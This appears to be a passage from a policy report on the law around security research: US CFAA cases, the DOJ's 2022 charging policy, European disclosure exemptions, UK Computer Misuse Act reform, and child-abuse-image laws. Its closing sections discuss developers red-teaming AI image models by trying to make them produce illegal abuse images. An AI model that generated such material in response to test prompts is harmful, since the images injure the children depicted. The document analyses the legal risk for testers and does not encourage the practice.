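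In March 2020 Judge John Bates held that breaking a public website's terms of service, as the researchers proposed to do, was not a crime under the CFAA. One of his concerns was that the opposite reading would let website owners decide what counts as a crime. Since the research was not criminal, he dismissed the case without deciding the free-speech question.

Researchers had reason to fear prosecution. In *Van Buren*, the U.S. Supreme Court cited *Sandvig* for Justice Department testimony that the department could prosecute breaches of terms of service that caused only minimal harm. *Van Buren* makes the result in *Sandvig* much more secure, but *Sandvig* is a trial court's ruling and does not bind other courts. It also does not stop a website from closing a researcher's accounts or suing for breach of contract.

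*hiQ v. LinkedIn* concerned a business, but researchers who collect public data rely on it. hiQ Labs used automated software to copy public LinkedIn profiles and sold employers predictions about which workers might leave. LinkedIn sent a letter in 2017 demanding that it stop, and hiQ went to court. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, sided with hiQ in 2019. The Supreme Court told the Ninth Circuit to reconsider the case after *Van Buren*, and the Ninth Circuit reached the same result in April 2022. It reasoned that a website open to anyone requires no authorization to visit, so visiting it after the owner objects is probably not access "without authorization".

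That was a preliminary ruling about who was likely to win. It also left in place the same court's 2016 decision in *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, which held that a company broke the Act by continuing to use password-protected pages after Facebook told it to stop, even though account holders had agreed to the access. A researcher who receives a letter telling them to stop has a much stronger legal position when accessing public pages than when accessing anything behind a login.

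hiQ still lost. In November 2022 the trial judge found that it had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended the next month with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ. A researcher can win the argument about hacking law and still owe damages under a contract.

### The 2022 charging policy, line by line

For people who access systems that are closed to them, the main protection is the policy the U.S. Department of Justice issued on 19 May 2022. Its 2014 predecessor did not specifically address security research. For cases based solely on terms-of-service violations, the older policy stated only that prosecution "may not be warranted". The justices in *Van Buren* cited that weak wording as a reason to take the danger of overreach seriously.

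The new instruction is firmer. According to Crowell & Moring's *DOJ's Revised Prosecutorial Guidelines* (2022), prosecutors should not pursue a case if the available evidence shows that the person's conduct was, and was intended to be, good-faith security research. Good intentions are therefore not enough if the test was reckless. The policy covers anyone, with or without a degree, an employer or a licence.

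Its definition of good faith closely follows the one in the copyright rules, and each part excludes somebody:

- "Solely" excludes someone looking for discrimination or fraud, who has to rely on the separate instruction about terms of service.
- The condition about avoiding harm concerns the plan and not the outcome, so an accident need not disqualify a careful tester. Downloading a whole customer database to prove that it is exposed probably would, when a single record would do.
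- "Primarily" would probably exclude a firm that keeps flaws secret so that it can sell ways into phones.

The policy has no rule for how prosecutors should treat a researcher who hopes for a reward, but it instructs them to take doubtful cases to the department's computer-crime section.

Under a second part of the policy, which follows *Van Buren*, prosecutors should not bring charges merely because someone embellished a dating profile, used a pseudonym on a social network that bans pseudonyms, or broke an access restriction in terms of service. They should focus on people who had no authorisation at all, or who knowingly entered a part of a system that was closed to them, such as another user's email. This part of the policy covers the *Sandvig* researchers better than the definition of security research does.

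The earlier policy already required prosecutors to consult the specialist section, as *Department Releases Intake and Charging Policy for Computer Crime Matters* (2016) records. Now, if the section advises against charges, prosecutors must also inform the Deputy Attorney General before going ahead, and in some cases get approval. A local prosecutor would therefore find it hard to bring a weak case without senior officials knowing.

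The policy covers only federal charges under one Act, so researchers could still be charged under wiretapping or fraud laws. It also cannot prevent an investigation, because agents may need to seize a researcher's computer to find out whether the work was in good faith. The department can easily withdraw the policy, and its manual for prosecutors states that the policy gives defendants no enforceable rights.

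State prosecutors can bring charges under their own states' hacking laws, some of which are broader than the federal Act, as the EFF pointed out in *DOJ's New CFAA Policy is a Good Start* (2022). In October 2021 Josh Renaud, a newspaper reporter in Missouri, found that a state website was exposing teachers' Social Security numbers in the code it sent to every visitor's browser. The newspaper told the state and delayed its story until the site was fixed. The governor still called Renaud a hacker and asked for a prosecution. A county prosecutor declined to bring charges four months later, but no federal policy would have required that decision.

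### What has changed since

It is hard to show that the policy has changed what prosecutors do, because there are no public figures on the cases they have declined because of it. When the department announced the policy, it said it had "never been interested in prosecuting good-faith computer security research", and Morrison Foerster's *Justice Department Revises Cyber Crime Charging Policy to Shield Good-Faith Security Research* describes the policy as putting a longstanding informal position in writing. If that is right, such prosecutions were already rare before 2022, so their rarity since then is weak evidence that the policy has had an effect. The policy more likely helps by making researchers, and the lawyers who advise them, more willing to accept legal risk.

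The policy remained in place after a change of administration and was still in the Department of Justice's manual in May 2026. In August 2026, disclose.io's *Policy Pulse* (2026), a weekly bulletin on security research law, reported that good-faith research still depended on the same statute and on prosecutors' discretion.

A presidential memorandum of 12 August prompted the bulletin. For the first time, it lets vetted private companies carry out offensive cyber operations against foreign criminal groups. Two officials must approve each operation, and each company must put up at least $1 million, which it forfeits if it breaks the rules. The memorandum does not amend the CFAA or mention security research. The bulletin quotes the law firm Crowell & Moring, which concluded that the memorandum "purports to provide federal criminal immunity" but does not appear to protect companies from civil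 claims. A company can therefore get advance approval to attack a criminal group, but a researcher who wants to warn a hospital about a flaw has no equivalent, and either could still be sued.

### Lawsuits over secrets

An iPhone exploit is the clearest recent example of the policy's limits. On 18 June 2026 Paradigm Shift Technology, a Spanish security firm, published details of the exploit, which it called usbliter8, along with working code. According to 9to5Mac's *New lawsuit alleges unpatchable Apple chip exploit was developed* (2026), the exploit let someone with physical access to certain older iPhones take control before the operating system loaded. The flaw was in permanent memory on Apple's A12 and A13 chips, so Apple could not fix existing phones with a software update. Paradigm Shift said it had coordinated the disclosure with Apple.

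The company that objected, Magnet Forensics, sells phone-unlocking tools to police. On 7 July it sued Paradigm Shift and Mario Del Gaudio in federal court in Georgia. Del Gaudio, an engineer, had worked for Magnet as a contractor until November 2024. Magnet alleged that he had spent months there working on the same flaw, and that he breached a contract and revealed a trade secret by taking part in Paradigm Shift's research. According to The Star's *iPhone hacking firm sues ex-worker over alleged theft of secrets* (2026), Magnet complained that publication had alerted Apple to the flaw, making the flaw less valuable to Magnet's customers. Paradigm Shift says the research was independent.

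Judge Victoria Calvert found that Magnet was likely to succeed on its trade-secret and contract claims, and on 21 July ordered the defendants to take down the article, the code and related material within about two days. She refused Magnet's request for an immediate search of their computers and accounts. Cult of Mac's *usbliter8 lawsuit forces 'unpatchable' iPhone hack offline* reports that she said Del Gaudio may have simply remembered how the exploit worked, without copying any files. The order is preliminary. The article had been public for more than a month when she issued it, so other people presumably have copies.

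Magnet did not need to show that anyone had entered a computer without permission. The July issue of *Policy Pulse* noted that the Justice Department's policy and companies' safe-harbour promises address anti-hacking laws but do not cover trade-secret or contract claims.

The case is a poor guide to the risk most researchers face. Both companies sell hacking tools to governments, and the dispute is partly about who owns a product. US trade-secret law also allows people to discover a secret independently or by taking apart a product they obtained lawfully, so an outsider who found the same flaw in a phone bought from a shop would have a strong defence. The people most at risk are former employees and contractors, and anyone who has signed a confidentiality agreement. They include many of the people who know a system best.

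In an older case, from 2013, Battelle Energy Alliance, which runs the Idaho National Laboratory, sued a former employee and his company, Southfork Security, over software that he planned to release. Battelle's eight claims included copyright infringement, trade-secret misappropriation and breach of contract. The federal district court in Idaho granted an emergency order without first hearing from the defendants and let Battelle copy a hard drive, partly because Southfork had written on its website, "We like hacking things and we don't want to stop." But when the judge learned that the code was already public, he refused a longer injunction, according to *Court Orders Imaging to Ensure Preservation of Self-Proclaimed Hacker's ESI*. The Georgia court did the reverse on both the copying and the published code, and a researcher could not have predicted either court's decision with much confidence.

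### Is prosecutors' restraint enough?

The case for relying on prosecutors' discretion is that they can weigh all the evidence of a tester's purpose, whereas a fixed rule would give intruders a checklist to satisfy and Congress would be slow to amend it. Prosecutors also already have this discretion, while "Aaron's Law", a 2013 bill that would have limited the CFAA to people who get past technical barriers, never came to a vote.

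Researchers reply that they have to decide whether to test before they know whether a prosecutor will charge them. The government generally has five years to bring federal charges, so a researcher who relies on the policy in 2026 could in theory be charged in 2030 if the department has abandoned it by then. A judge might well agree that this was unfair, but the researcher would have to argue it as a criminal defendant. That risk weighs most on students and hobbyists, who have no employer to pay for a lawyer.

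Prosecutors' discretion seems to protect researchers tolerably well from federal charges. The policy is clear about ordinary cases, it has outlasted the administration that wrote it, and the consultation rules make a prosecution that departs from it unlikely. The argument for legal certainty is much stronger for private lawsuits, which prosecutors don't control. A company embarrassed by a flaw has less reason than a prosecutor to consider the public interest, and it can bring whichever claim suits it.

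If Congress wrote the policy's definition into the CFAA as an exemption from both charges and lawsuits, researchers would no longer depend on a policy that could be withdrawn, or face the threat of civil claims under that Act. The exemption would not have helped hiQ against LinkedIn's contract claim or kept the iPhone research online. To help in such cases, Congress would also have to limit the use of contract and trade-secret law against researchers. That would be harder to justify, because companies have legitimate reasons to hold former staff to their promises. The Star mentions, for example, a man who worked for the defence contractor L3Harris and was sentenced to more than seven years in prison for stealing its hacking tools and selling them to a Russian broker.

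## What have other countries written into their hacking laws?

In the United States, researchers who test without permission rely largely on a promise from federal prosecutors. Some European countries have written protection into law instead, including Belgium in 2023 and Portugal in December 2025. Latvia and Germany have drafted rules. The British government has promised a defence, but only about 300 people would qualify for the version that became public in May 2026.

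All of these rules concern entering a computer. Lawmakers had already faced a similar problem with the programs that people use to do it.

### Bans on hacking tools

More than 75 countries, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Germany, have joined the Council of Europe's 2001 Convention on Cybercrime, usually known as the Budapest Convention. Article 6 requires them to criminalise making, selling, obtaining or distributing a program "designed or adapted primarily" for hacking offences, or a password or access code, if the person intends it to be used for such an offence. Its second paragraph rules out liability where the purpose is not to commit an offence, "such as for the authorised testing or protection of a computer system".

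The convention therefore separates a defender's tool from an attacker's by the tool's main purpose and the user's intent. The drafters had considered covering only tools built exclusively for crime, but thought prosecutors would find that almost impossible to prove. They also rejected a ban on every tool that could serve a hacker, which would have left intent as the only safeguard. They compromised on the word "primarily", which they expected to exclude most dual-use programs. This works well for a network scanner, but less well for a collection of working attacks such as Metasploit, which security firms use every day and criminals also use.

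Britain left the design test out of section 3A of the *Computer Misuse Act 1990*, which Parliament added in 2006. The section applies to any "article", including a program or data. It is an offence to make or supply one intending it to be used for hacking, to obtain one for that purpose, or to supply one believing it is likely to be used that way. The maximum sentence is two years. The last of these offences worries people who publish security tools, because anyone who puts a password cracker online knows that some criminals will download it. The Crown Prosecution Service, which brings most criminal cases in England and Wales, tells prosecutors in its guidance to consider whether the tool was developed solely for crime, whether it is sold through legitimate channels and whether many people use it lawfully. In effect, this restores much of the design test, but the service can change its guidance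 without asking Parliament.

Germany's version, section 202c of its Criminal Code, took effect in August 2007. It punishes anyone who prepares a hacking offence by making, obtaining or distributing a program "whose purpose" is to commit one. It was unclear whether that meant the purpose of the author, the seller or the user. Some German developers took their tools offline or moved them abroad. A computer magazine tested the law by reporting the government's cyber-defence agency, the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), for pointing the public to a password cracker, but prosecutors declined to act.

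Three people then complained to the Federal Constitutional Court: the head of a firm that tests companies' defences, a university lecturer who taught with such tools, and a private computer user. In May 2009 a panel of judges refused to hear them because it found that section 202c did not threaten any of them. The panel explained that a program falls under the ban only if somebody wrote or altered it intending to use it for an offence, and that intention shows outwardly, for example in the program's design or in advertising aimed at criminals. It isn't enough that the program is suitable for hacking. The judges also said that a security firm that collects genuine malware to test its customers' defences is not preparing an offence, because it has the customer's permission. The firm does take a legal risk if it passes the malware to people it has no reason to trust.

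This reading settled most of the worry about tools in Germany, but its protection is limited because German law, like the British and international rules, defines a criminal tool by reference to the crime of hacking. A tester's programs are lawful if the owner has agreed to the test, because the test is then not a crime. Without that agreement, the test may be an offence whatever the motive, and a program written for it may be illegal too. An exemption for tools therefore does little for people who test without permission unless the law also permits the test.

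### The Modern Solution case

Germany prosecuted a freelance programmer who had reported a security flaw to Modern Solution, a company whose software connected small retailers to large online marketplaces. In June 2021, while looking into a fault for one of the company's customers, he found a password stored in readable form inside the software. The password opened a database holding details of about 700,000 shoppers, most of whom had nothing to do with his client. He told the company, and a blogger who covers online retail published the story. The company filed a criminal complaint, and police searched the programmer's home and took his equipment.

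German law punishes anyone who gains unauthorised access to data by overcoming a special protection. The dispute was over whether a password that anyone with the software could read counted as such a protection. The local court in Jülich thought it did not and at first refused to hold a trial. The regional court in Aachen disagreed, because even a weak password shows that the owner wants to keep others out. In January 2024 the Jülich court convicted the programmer and fined him €3,000. The Aachen court rejected his appeal that November, and the conviction later became final. His reason for accessing the data could affect the sentence but was not a defence.

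A case from the same year, by contrast, ended without charges. Security researcher Lilith Wittmann found that a campaign app used by the Christian Democratic Union, one of Germany's main parties, exposed data on about 18,500 canvassers. The party reported her to the police, then apologised and withdrew the complaint. Berlin prosecutors dropped the investigation because the app had not protected the data, so she had not overcome any security measure. By then the Chaos Computer Club, Germany's largest association of hackers, had announced that it would stop reporting flaws to the party.

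The two cases mean that a German researcher who finds a completely open database commits no offence, but may commit one if the database has even useless protection. Researchers often can't tell whether a database is protected without trying to get in.

In November 2024 the German justice ministry published a draft to change this. Access would no longer count as unauthorised if the person intended to find a security flaw and report it to the operator, the manufacturer or the BSI, and if the access was necessary to find it. The governing coalition collapsed within days, and the draft lapsed. The coalition that took office in 2025 also promised legal certainty for security research. The draft might not have protected the Modern Solution programmer, since he had set out to fix a fault for a customer, and a court would have had to decide when his purpose changed.

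The BSI is one of the places to which the earlier draft directed reports. According to *Policy Pulse*, an interior ministry draft of July 2026 would require it to tell Germany's foreign intelligence service about software flaws, including ones without a fix. Researchers who want a flaw closed may then prefer to tell the manufacturer instead.

### Testing without the owner's permission

Belgium, Portugal and Latvia placed their rules in or beside their general cybersecurity laws, and each chose its own conditions. The European Union's NIS2 Directive of 2022, which sets security duties for important organisations, requires member states to name a body to coordinate vulnerability reports. Its preamble encourages but does not require them to protect researchers from prosecution and civil liability.

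| | Belgium (2023, revised 2024) | Portugal (December 2025) | Latvia (draft, July 2026) | Germany (draft, November 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who qualifies** | Anyone | Anyone | Anyone testing essential or important services or critical infrastructure | Anyone |
| **Acts allowed** | Those necessary and proportionate to confirm and report a flaw | Proportionate tests, excluding listed techniques such as phishing and malware | Those necessary to find, verify and report a flaw, without endangering the system | Access necessary to find a flaw |
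| **Does motive count?** | Yes: no intent to defraud or harm | Yes: improving security, with no gain beyond normal professional pay | Not in the operative text | Yes: intent to find and report a flaw |
| **Reporting deadline** | First notice within 24 hours, full report within 72 | Immediately | Report required; the organisation must then tell the authority and fix the flaw | None fixed |
| **Limits on data taken** | Only what confirming the flaw requires | Only what is necessary; delete within 10 days of the fix | Only what finding the flaw requires | Only what finding the flaw requires |
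| **Immunity** | No offence under the main hacking provisions | No punishment under the cybercrime law | The ministry considers such access lawful; criminal law unchanged | Access would not be "unauthorised" |

The Belgian rule is the oldest of the four and probably the most useful to an outsider. A researcher needs no employer, qualification or prior agreement, except to test systems that belong to certain bodies such as the police and the intelligence services. In return, the researcher must notify both the organisation and the Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium, a government agency, within 24 hours, and may not publish the flaw without the agency's consent. The deadline is hard to meet for someone who tests systems in the evenings after work. It also gives the police a fairly simple way to check a suspect's claim to be a researcher, since they can find out whether the suspect sent a report.

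The ban on publishing without consent is a larger concession. The threat of publication often makes a slow company fix its product, and in Belgium an official decides whether a researcher can publish. The immunity covers only Belgian criminal law, so a researcher in Ghent who tests a server in Lyon has to consider French law as well. An owner can also still sue over anything that went beyond what was necessary.

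Portugal relies more on a list of banned techniques. *A Safer Future for Security Research*, by HackerOne, a company that runs reward programmes for people who report flaws, lists denial-of-service attacks, social engineering, phishing, credential theft and installing malware among them. Such a list helps researchers because they can read it before they start, whereas a word like "proportionate" becomes clear only after a court has applied it. Many real intrusions begin with a fake email, but the Portuguese exemption doesn't cover testing whether a company's staff would fall for one, so a tester still needs the company's agreement.

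The condition about money may cause more trouble, because Portugal allows a researcher to earn a normal professional income but not to seek any other economic advantage. An employee of a security firm is presumably safe, but a freelancer who finds a flaw and then hopes for a reward is in a weaker position, especially if the system's owner has no reward programme and sees the request as extortion.

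### Latvia and the problem of accidents

Unlike the others, the Latvian draft bases protection on whether the researcher's actions are necessary and what effects they have, rather than on intent. The actions must not overburden the system or endanger its security, data or continued operation. The defence ministry addressed its consultation to "good-faith security researchers", but *Policy Pulse* pointed out in August 2026 that the proposed rule itself does not mention intent.

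If two researchers send the same harmless request to two hospitals, and one hospital's server crashes because it is twenty years old, the researcher who contacted that hospital could lose protection. *Policy Pulse* describes this as protecting "the research that turned out fine". The ministry's explanatory note puts the risk on the researcher, who must hold back unless certain that an action is safe. The note also forbids researchers from using a flaw to check how serious it is.

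A test based on effects has some merit. A hospital that loses its appointment system suffers the same harm whatever the researcher intended, and courts can establish a crash more easily than a motive. But few testers can be certain how someone else's system will react, so cautious ones would avoid fragile systems, which are often the ones that most need testing. *Policy Pulse* suggests adding intent to the rule and treating a harmful effect as evidence against the researcher, who could rebut it.

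The draft's second weakness is that it would amend the cybersecurity law but not the criminal law. According to the explanatory note, permitted testing would not count as "arbitrary access" under the Criminal Law, but the note does not bind prosecutors or judges. This is a practical concern in Latvia, where police began criminal proceedings on 29 June 2026, a month before the consultation opened, against Elvis Strazdiņš, a cybersecurity expert who had publicly analysed a data breach at the state forestry company.

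The draft is more generous to researchers than its counterparts in one respect. According to its explanatory note, organisations could not use the terms of their own disclosure programmes to narrow a researcher's legal rights.

### Have these rules been used?

There seem to be no public figures on how many prosecutions the Belgian or Portuguese rules have prevented. The number of flaws reported would not show the rules' effect either, since reports can rise because software is worse, more people are looking or a new office has opened to receive them. The Portuguese exemption is also too recent to have much of a record.

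The clearest evidence comes from individual cases in countries without such a rule, like those in Germany and Latvia. These cases show that prosecutors sometimes pursue people who were trying to help, but not how often. The British security industry argues that countries with looser rules have not reported any difficulty in prosecuting criminals. That is mildly reassuring, although the industry has an interest in the answer and prosecutors may have had no reason to report such difficulties.

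### Britain's long wait for a defence

The UK Parliament passed the Computer Misuse Act after a 1980s hacking incident involving the Duke of Edinburgh's electronic mailbox. The courts had found that existing law did not cover what the hackers did, so the Act created a broad new offence. Under section 1, a person commits a crime by making a computer perform any function with intent to gain access that they know is unauthorised. This applies even if the attempt fails, and a good purpose is no defence.

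A 2005 case showed how broad the law was. Daniel Cuthbert, a security consultant, had given £30 to an appeal for victims of the Indian Ocean tsunami. He began to suspect the website was fake and typed a few characters into the address bar to see how it would respond. The site was genuine, and its alarms went off. A London magistrates' court convicted Cuthbert and fined him £400, although the judge expressed regret at having to do so.

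CyberUp, a campaign backed by security companies, has pressed for reform since 2020, when it reported that 80% of the security professionals it surveyed worried about prosecution for doing their jobs. The campaign supports a defence for people whose actions were necessary to detect or prevent crime, or were justified in the public interest. Courts would weigh the likely harm and benefit of the actions, whether they were proportionate, and the person's intent and competence. This defence would cover far more than looking for flaws. Security firms also want to enter computers that criminals control, to see whom the criminals are attacking.

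Computer Weekly's *Computer Misuse Act reform to move forward in National Security Bill* describes how slowly British governments responded to calls for reform. In May 2021 Priti Patel, then home secretary, announced plans to explore changing the law. A consultation in February 2023 disappointed campaigners. In January 2025 the science minister, Patrick Vallance, rejected an amendment that would have created a defence, arguing that criminals could exploit it. Meanwhile, researchers described the risks they faced. Simon Whittaker, a consultant in Belfast, told the magazine that police had come to his door after wrongly linking his research to WannaCry, the malicious software that disrupted British hospitals in 2017.

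The government changed its position on 3 December 2025, when Dan Jarvis, the security minister, said it was looking at changing the law to create a defence for researchers to "spot and share vulnerabilities", according to the CyberUp Campaign's *Latest News*. By February, the technology minister Kanishka Narayan was telling a committee of MPs that the government would definitely reform the Act and only had to decide how, according to TheyWorkForYou's *New Clause 18* (2026). Narayan refused to limit the defence to operators of essential services, because a workable defence would have to cover the whole economy. On 13 May 2026 the King's Speech, which sets out the government's plans for new laws, included reform of the Act in a National Security Bill, a step CyberUp called "a genuine turning point".

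### A defence for about 300 people

On 21 May, The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one* described the plan, citing people whom officials had briefed. The defence would cover only the scanning of systems connected to the internet. Researchers would have to stop as soon as they identified a vulnerability, so they could not check whether it was real or how serious it was. They could not direct anyone else to do the work. They would also have to be British nationals with accreditation from the UK Cyber Security Council, the body that grants chartered status in the profession. Officials told the sources that about 300 people held this accreditation, or 0.4% of a workforce of nearly 70,000.

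The defence would leave out most of the people who report flaws, including hobbyists, students, academics, foreign researchers, people who live on rewards from companies, and even most professionals. Jen Ellis, a policy consultant who advises the government, said that rules tied to qualifications would "criminalise the individual, not the act". Others called the plan "pay to play". Daniel Cuthbert would probably have failed several of the requirements, as would a junior employee working under a chartered manager at a large security firm.

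The requirement to stop at discovery may be the worse problem. A scan often shows only that a system appears to run an old version of a program. The owner may have fixed the flaw in another way, and companies that receive hundreds of such reports tend to ignore those without proof. Belgium, by contrast, lets researchers confirm that the flaw exists. Commercial services such as Shodan and Censys also scan the whole internet continuously from outside the United Kingdom, so the defence would protect scanning whose results British researchers can already buy from abroad.

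The proposal also did not address whether an AI agent's work counts as a test that the accredited person carried out personally. Security firms increasingly use such agents to look for flaws, so if their work doesn't count, the defence could be out of date before it takes effect.

The plan would cover few people, as a licence does, and like any statutory defence it would help them only after a prosecutor had brought charges.

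### The government's reasons for caution

Ministers fear that intruders will claim the defence. In the House of Lords debate of 4 March 2026, Lord Fuller warned of a "hacker's charter". Lord Katz replied for the government that the defence would include safeguards, which system owners had helped to shape. He promised protection for "trusted" researchers and said officials had briefed more than 100 industry and expert stakeholders (Hansard, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2026). The owners' involvement matters because the defence would remove some of their control over who tests their systems, and they would suffer the damage if a test went wrong.

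There is a reasonable case for some of the limits. An intruder's first steps look much like a researcher's, and police who find someone inside a company's network can't easily tell which they have caught. Accreditation gives the police a name, a professional record and a body that can discipline its members. If the law forbids going beyond a scan, they can check the company's logs to see whether someone did. The people the government prosecutes are also often young and skilled, and could easily learn to describe their activities as research.

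Other countries address the same concern with less restrictive conditions, though. Belgium requires a report within a day, and Portugal bans the techniques most likely to do damage. An intruder who steals data and tells nobody, or who asks for money, fails both countries' conditions. Neither country's rule depends on the researcher's nationality or professional status. Unless British ministers have evidence that these conditions have failed abroad, the nationality and chartered status requirements seem to add little security for the number of honest people they exclude. The Home Office did not defend the details of the proposal when The Record published them. It said it valued the industry's input and would continue to refine the proposal.

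The alternative is to let prosecutors decide which cases to pursue. One researcher, whose company works with the police, told a senior officer that they had entered a criminal's network during an investigation. The officer told them not to worry, because the Crown Prosecution Service would consider the public interest. The officer was probably right, since prosecutions like Cuthbert's are rare. But a police officer's opinion isn't enough for an insurer to price a policy or for a manager to responsibly instruct staff. Industry groups say that some British firms already route sensitive research through countries with clearer laws.

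### Where the British reform stands

Two bills with similar names have caused some confusion. The National Security (State Threats) Bill, which became law on 8 July 2026, concerns bodies that act for hostile foreign powers, according to the government's *National Security (State Threats) Bill 2026* (2026) notice. After that date, the government still expected to change the Computer Misuse Act through a "forthcoming" National Security Bill, according to the CyberUp Campaign's *Campaign mentioned as several peers call for CMA reform in CSR Bill*. The defence is therefore still a proposal, so researchers cannot rely on it.

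Supporters in the House of Lords also tried to press for a defence through another bill, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Their Amendment 164 would require ministers to report within 12 months on whether researchers, testers and people who track attackers need a defence, and to consider how other countries handle the question. It would not create the defence itself. Its sponsors include a Liberal Democrat, two Conservatives and an independent. The committee met on 1 and 3 September 2026 without reaching the amendment, *Policy Pulse* reported, and had one more sitting scheduled, on 9 September.

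The government's package also includes Cybercrime Risk Orders, which would let courts restrict what suspected hackers do before a prosecution is ready. A National Crime Agency official quoted in *Police Chiefs Cite TfL Hack in Push for Cybercrime Risk Orders* (Poireault, 2026) expected these orders in late 2027 or early 2028. If the defence follows the same timetable, British researchers will have waited about eight years since the campaign for it began.

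## How do laws against illegal content treat people who test for it?

Hacking laws depend mostly on permission, but nobody can give permission to make or possess child sexual abuse material (CSAM). A developer that tests its own model's safeguards by getting it to produce an abuse image may have committed a serious crime. In April 2026 Britain passed an Act that lets the government exempt chosen testers, but ministers do not appear to have made the regulations the exemption requires. The United States has no such exemption.

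### Why the owner's consent is irrelevant

A ban on hacking protects a computer's owner, who can waive that protection. A company can't waive a ban on child abuse images in the same way, even if it owns the model and the servers, because the ban protects the children in the images and the company has no right to consent on their behalf.

Unlike a test of a bank's network, which ends with a report, a test that gets a model to produce abuse images also leaves the tester with illegal material. It is a crime to make the images, keep them or show them to a colleague, even as proof that a safeguard failed.

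Lawmakers banned possessing images of child sexual abuse, as well as producing them, because each image is a lasting record of the abuse and every new viewer adds to the child's injury. People who collect the images also create demand for more. In *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), the U.S. Supreme Court accepted such reasons for letting states punish people who keep images of real children at home.

These reasons apply less directly when a computer generated the picture and no child was photographed. The British government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* gives others. Offenders often generate images of real children, including past victims, and use the images for grooming and blackmail. The factsheet mentions one anonymous webpage with links to AI models that offenders had adapted to reproduce the likenesses of 128 named victims. Large numbers of realistic fakes could also make it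 harder for police to identify children who need help.

English law treats a realistic AI image like a photograph. The Protection of Children Act 1978 covers "pseudo-photographs", which are images that appear to be photographs, regardless of how they were made. The maximum sentence for making one is 10 years. A separate offence covers drawings and other unrealistic images.

### Claimed research in the English courts

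In England, a person who possesses an abuse image or shows one to somebody else has a defence if they prove they had a "legitimate reason". The leading case on this defence for researchers is *Atkins v DPP*, which the Divisional Court decided in 2000. Antony Atkins, a lecturer in English at Bristol University, had abuse images on his computer and said they were for academic research, but a magistrate did not believe him.

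The appeal judges accepted that research could be a legitimate reason. They told trial courts to treat such claims with "a measure of scepticism" and to decide whether the accused was a genuine researcher who could not avoid having the material, or someone with an unhealthy interest using research as a pretence. For an AI tester, the hard part would be showing that the material was unavoidable, because a prosecutor could point to tests that don't produce illegal images.

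The ruling also made the defence of legitimate reason much less useful. The judges held that a person who deliberately saves an image from the internet has "made" it, because a new copy now exists, and that the defence does not apply to making. A researcher could therefore have a defence for possessing an image but not for downloading it. The court quashed Atkins's convictions for possessing copies that his web browser had stored automatically, since prosecutors had not shown that he knew about them.

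The judges decided *Goodland v DPP* at the same time, and lawyers usually cite the two cases together, although *Goodland* did not involve research. The defendant had taped together parts of two photographs. The court held that this was not a pseudo-photograph because it was obviously two pictures taped together, but suggested that a photocopy might have been one. The test is whether the result looks like a photograph, and the output of a modern image model easily can.

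The Sexual Offences Act 2003 partly closed the gap for people who make copies. A person charged with making an image now has a defence if they prove that making it was necessary to prevent, detect or investigate crime, or for criminal proceedings. This suits a police analyst, or a network administrator who has to copy a file to report it. In 2004 prosecutors and police chiefs signed a memorandum on how they would apply the defence. In it they reassured people whose work brings them into contact with such images, and warned others not to look for them on their own initiative.

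An AI developer could argue that a safety test prevents crime because offenders can't use the gaps it closes. But the developer would have to prove that making the image was necessary. No English court seems to have accepted that argument in a reported case, and few companies would want to rely on it without a precedent.

Germany has a similar gap. Section 184b of its Criminal Code exempts people who obtain, possess or pass on abuse material solely to carry out official or professional duties, or tasks agreed with a public authority, but the exemption does not mention producing the material. A company's safety staff might qualify, though a hobbyist would not.

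British law is easier on people who hold terrorist information, such as bomb-making instructions, than on people who hold abuse images. Collecting terrorist information can lead to up to 15 years in prison, but "reasonable excuse" is a defence, and since 2019 the Terrorism Act has stated that journalism and academic research count. The accused only has to produce some evidence of the excuse, and prosecutors must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt, whereas a person with an abuse image must prove their defence. The difference makes sense because a manual causes harm only when someone uses it.

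Police can arrest someone even when this defence applies. In 2008 police held Rizwaan Sabir, a postgraduate student at Nottingham University, for about a week over an al-Qaeda manual he had downloaded from a US government website for his studies. They released him without charge and later paid him £20,000.

### No research defence in the United States

American courts do not consider whether a researcher is sincere. In the 1990s, Larry Matthews, a radio journalist, sent and received abuse images in online chat rooms. He said he was posing as a trader to investigate a story. The trial judge refused to let him argue a defence under the First Amendment, which protects free speech and the press. Matthews then pleaded guilty, keeping his right to appeal, and received 18 months in prison. In *United States v. Matthews* (2000), a federal appeals court upheld the conviction. No jury had to decide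 whether he was telling the truth, because a journalistic purpose would not have been a defence.

The main federal statute on child sexual abuse images, 18 U.S.C. 2252A, has two narrow defences. One protects a person who had fewer than three images and promptly, in good faith, either took reasonable steps to destroy them or reported them to the police, without letting anyone but the police see them. It is meant for someone who comes across an image by accident. An AI tester whose program sends several hundred requests overnight could exceed the limit within minutes. The defence also covers only possession, not production.

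The other defence applies if no real child was used to make the image. Congress added it in 2003, after the Supreme Court ruled in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* that the government could not ban virtual images merely because they looked real. The defence is not available if the image shows an identifiable child. A tester often can't know whether a generated face belongs to somebody whose photographs were in the training data.

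A federal obscenity law, 18 U.S.C. 1466A, also makes it a crime to produce, distribute or possess an obscene image of a child engaged in sexual conduct, even if the child does not exist. Producing one carries at least five years in prison.

A recent ruling has complicated part of that statute. Prosecutors charged Steven Anderegg with using Stable Diffusion, a widely available image model, to make realistic abuse images, and with sending some to a child under 16. The trial judge dismissed the possession charge because the Supreme Court had held in *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) that people may possess obscene material in their own homes. The government appealed only that dismissal. In *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg* (2026), decided on 25 August, Judge John Lee of the Seventh Circuit wrote that image-generating technology complicates the lines the Supreme Court drew in older cases.

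Gullon-Scott (2026), in *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive*, summarises the ruling as allowing a person to privately possess AI-generated abuse images at home, provided that the images show no real person and never leave the house. The ruling is narrow, and Lee invited the Supreme Court to revisit the precedents behind it. Calvert (2026), in *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must*, also argues that the Supreme Court needs to clarify the law.

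The decision barely helps AI testers. They work in offices and on rented servers, and they have to share their results with the people who can fix the model. They also produce images as well as possessing them, and the trial judge had let the charges of producing and distributing stand. The Seventh Circuit hears appeals only from Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, so courts elsewhere need not follow the decision.

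### A test that is lawful only if the model passes

Under these rules, an AI developer who tests a model by asking it for an illegal image has made that image if the model complies. Even if the model refuses, the developer may have broken the law, because both countries punish attempts, and someone who writes a request hoping to find a gap in the model's safeguards arguably intends it to produce the image.

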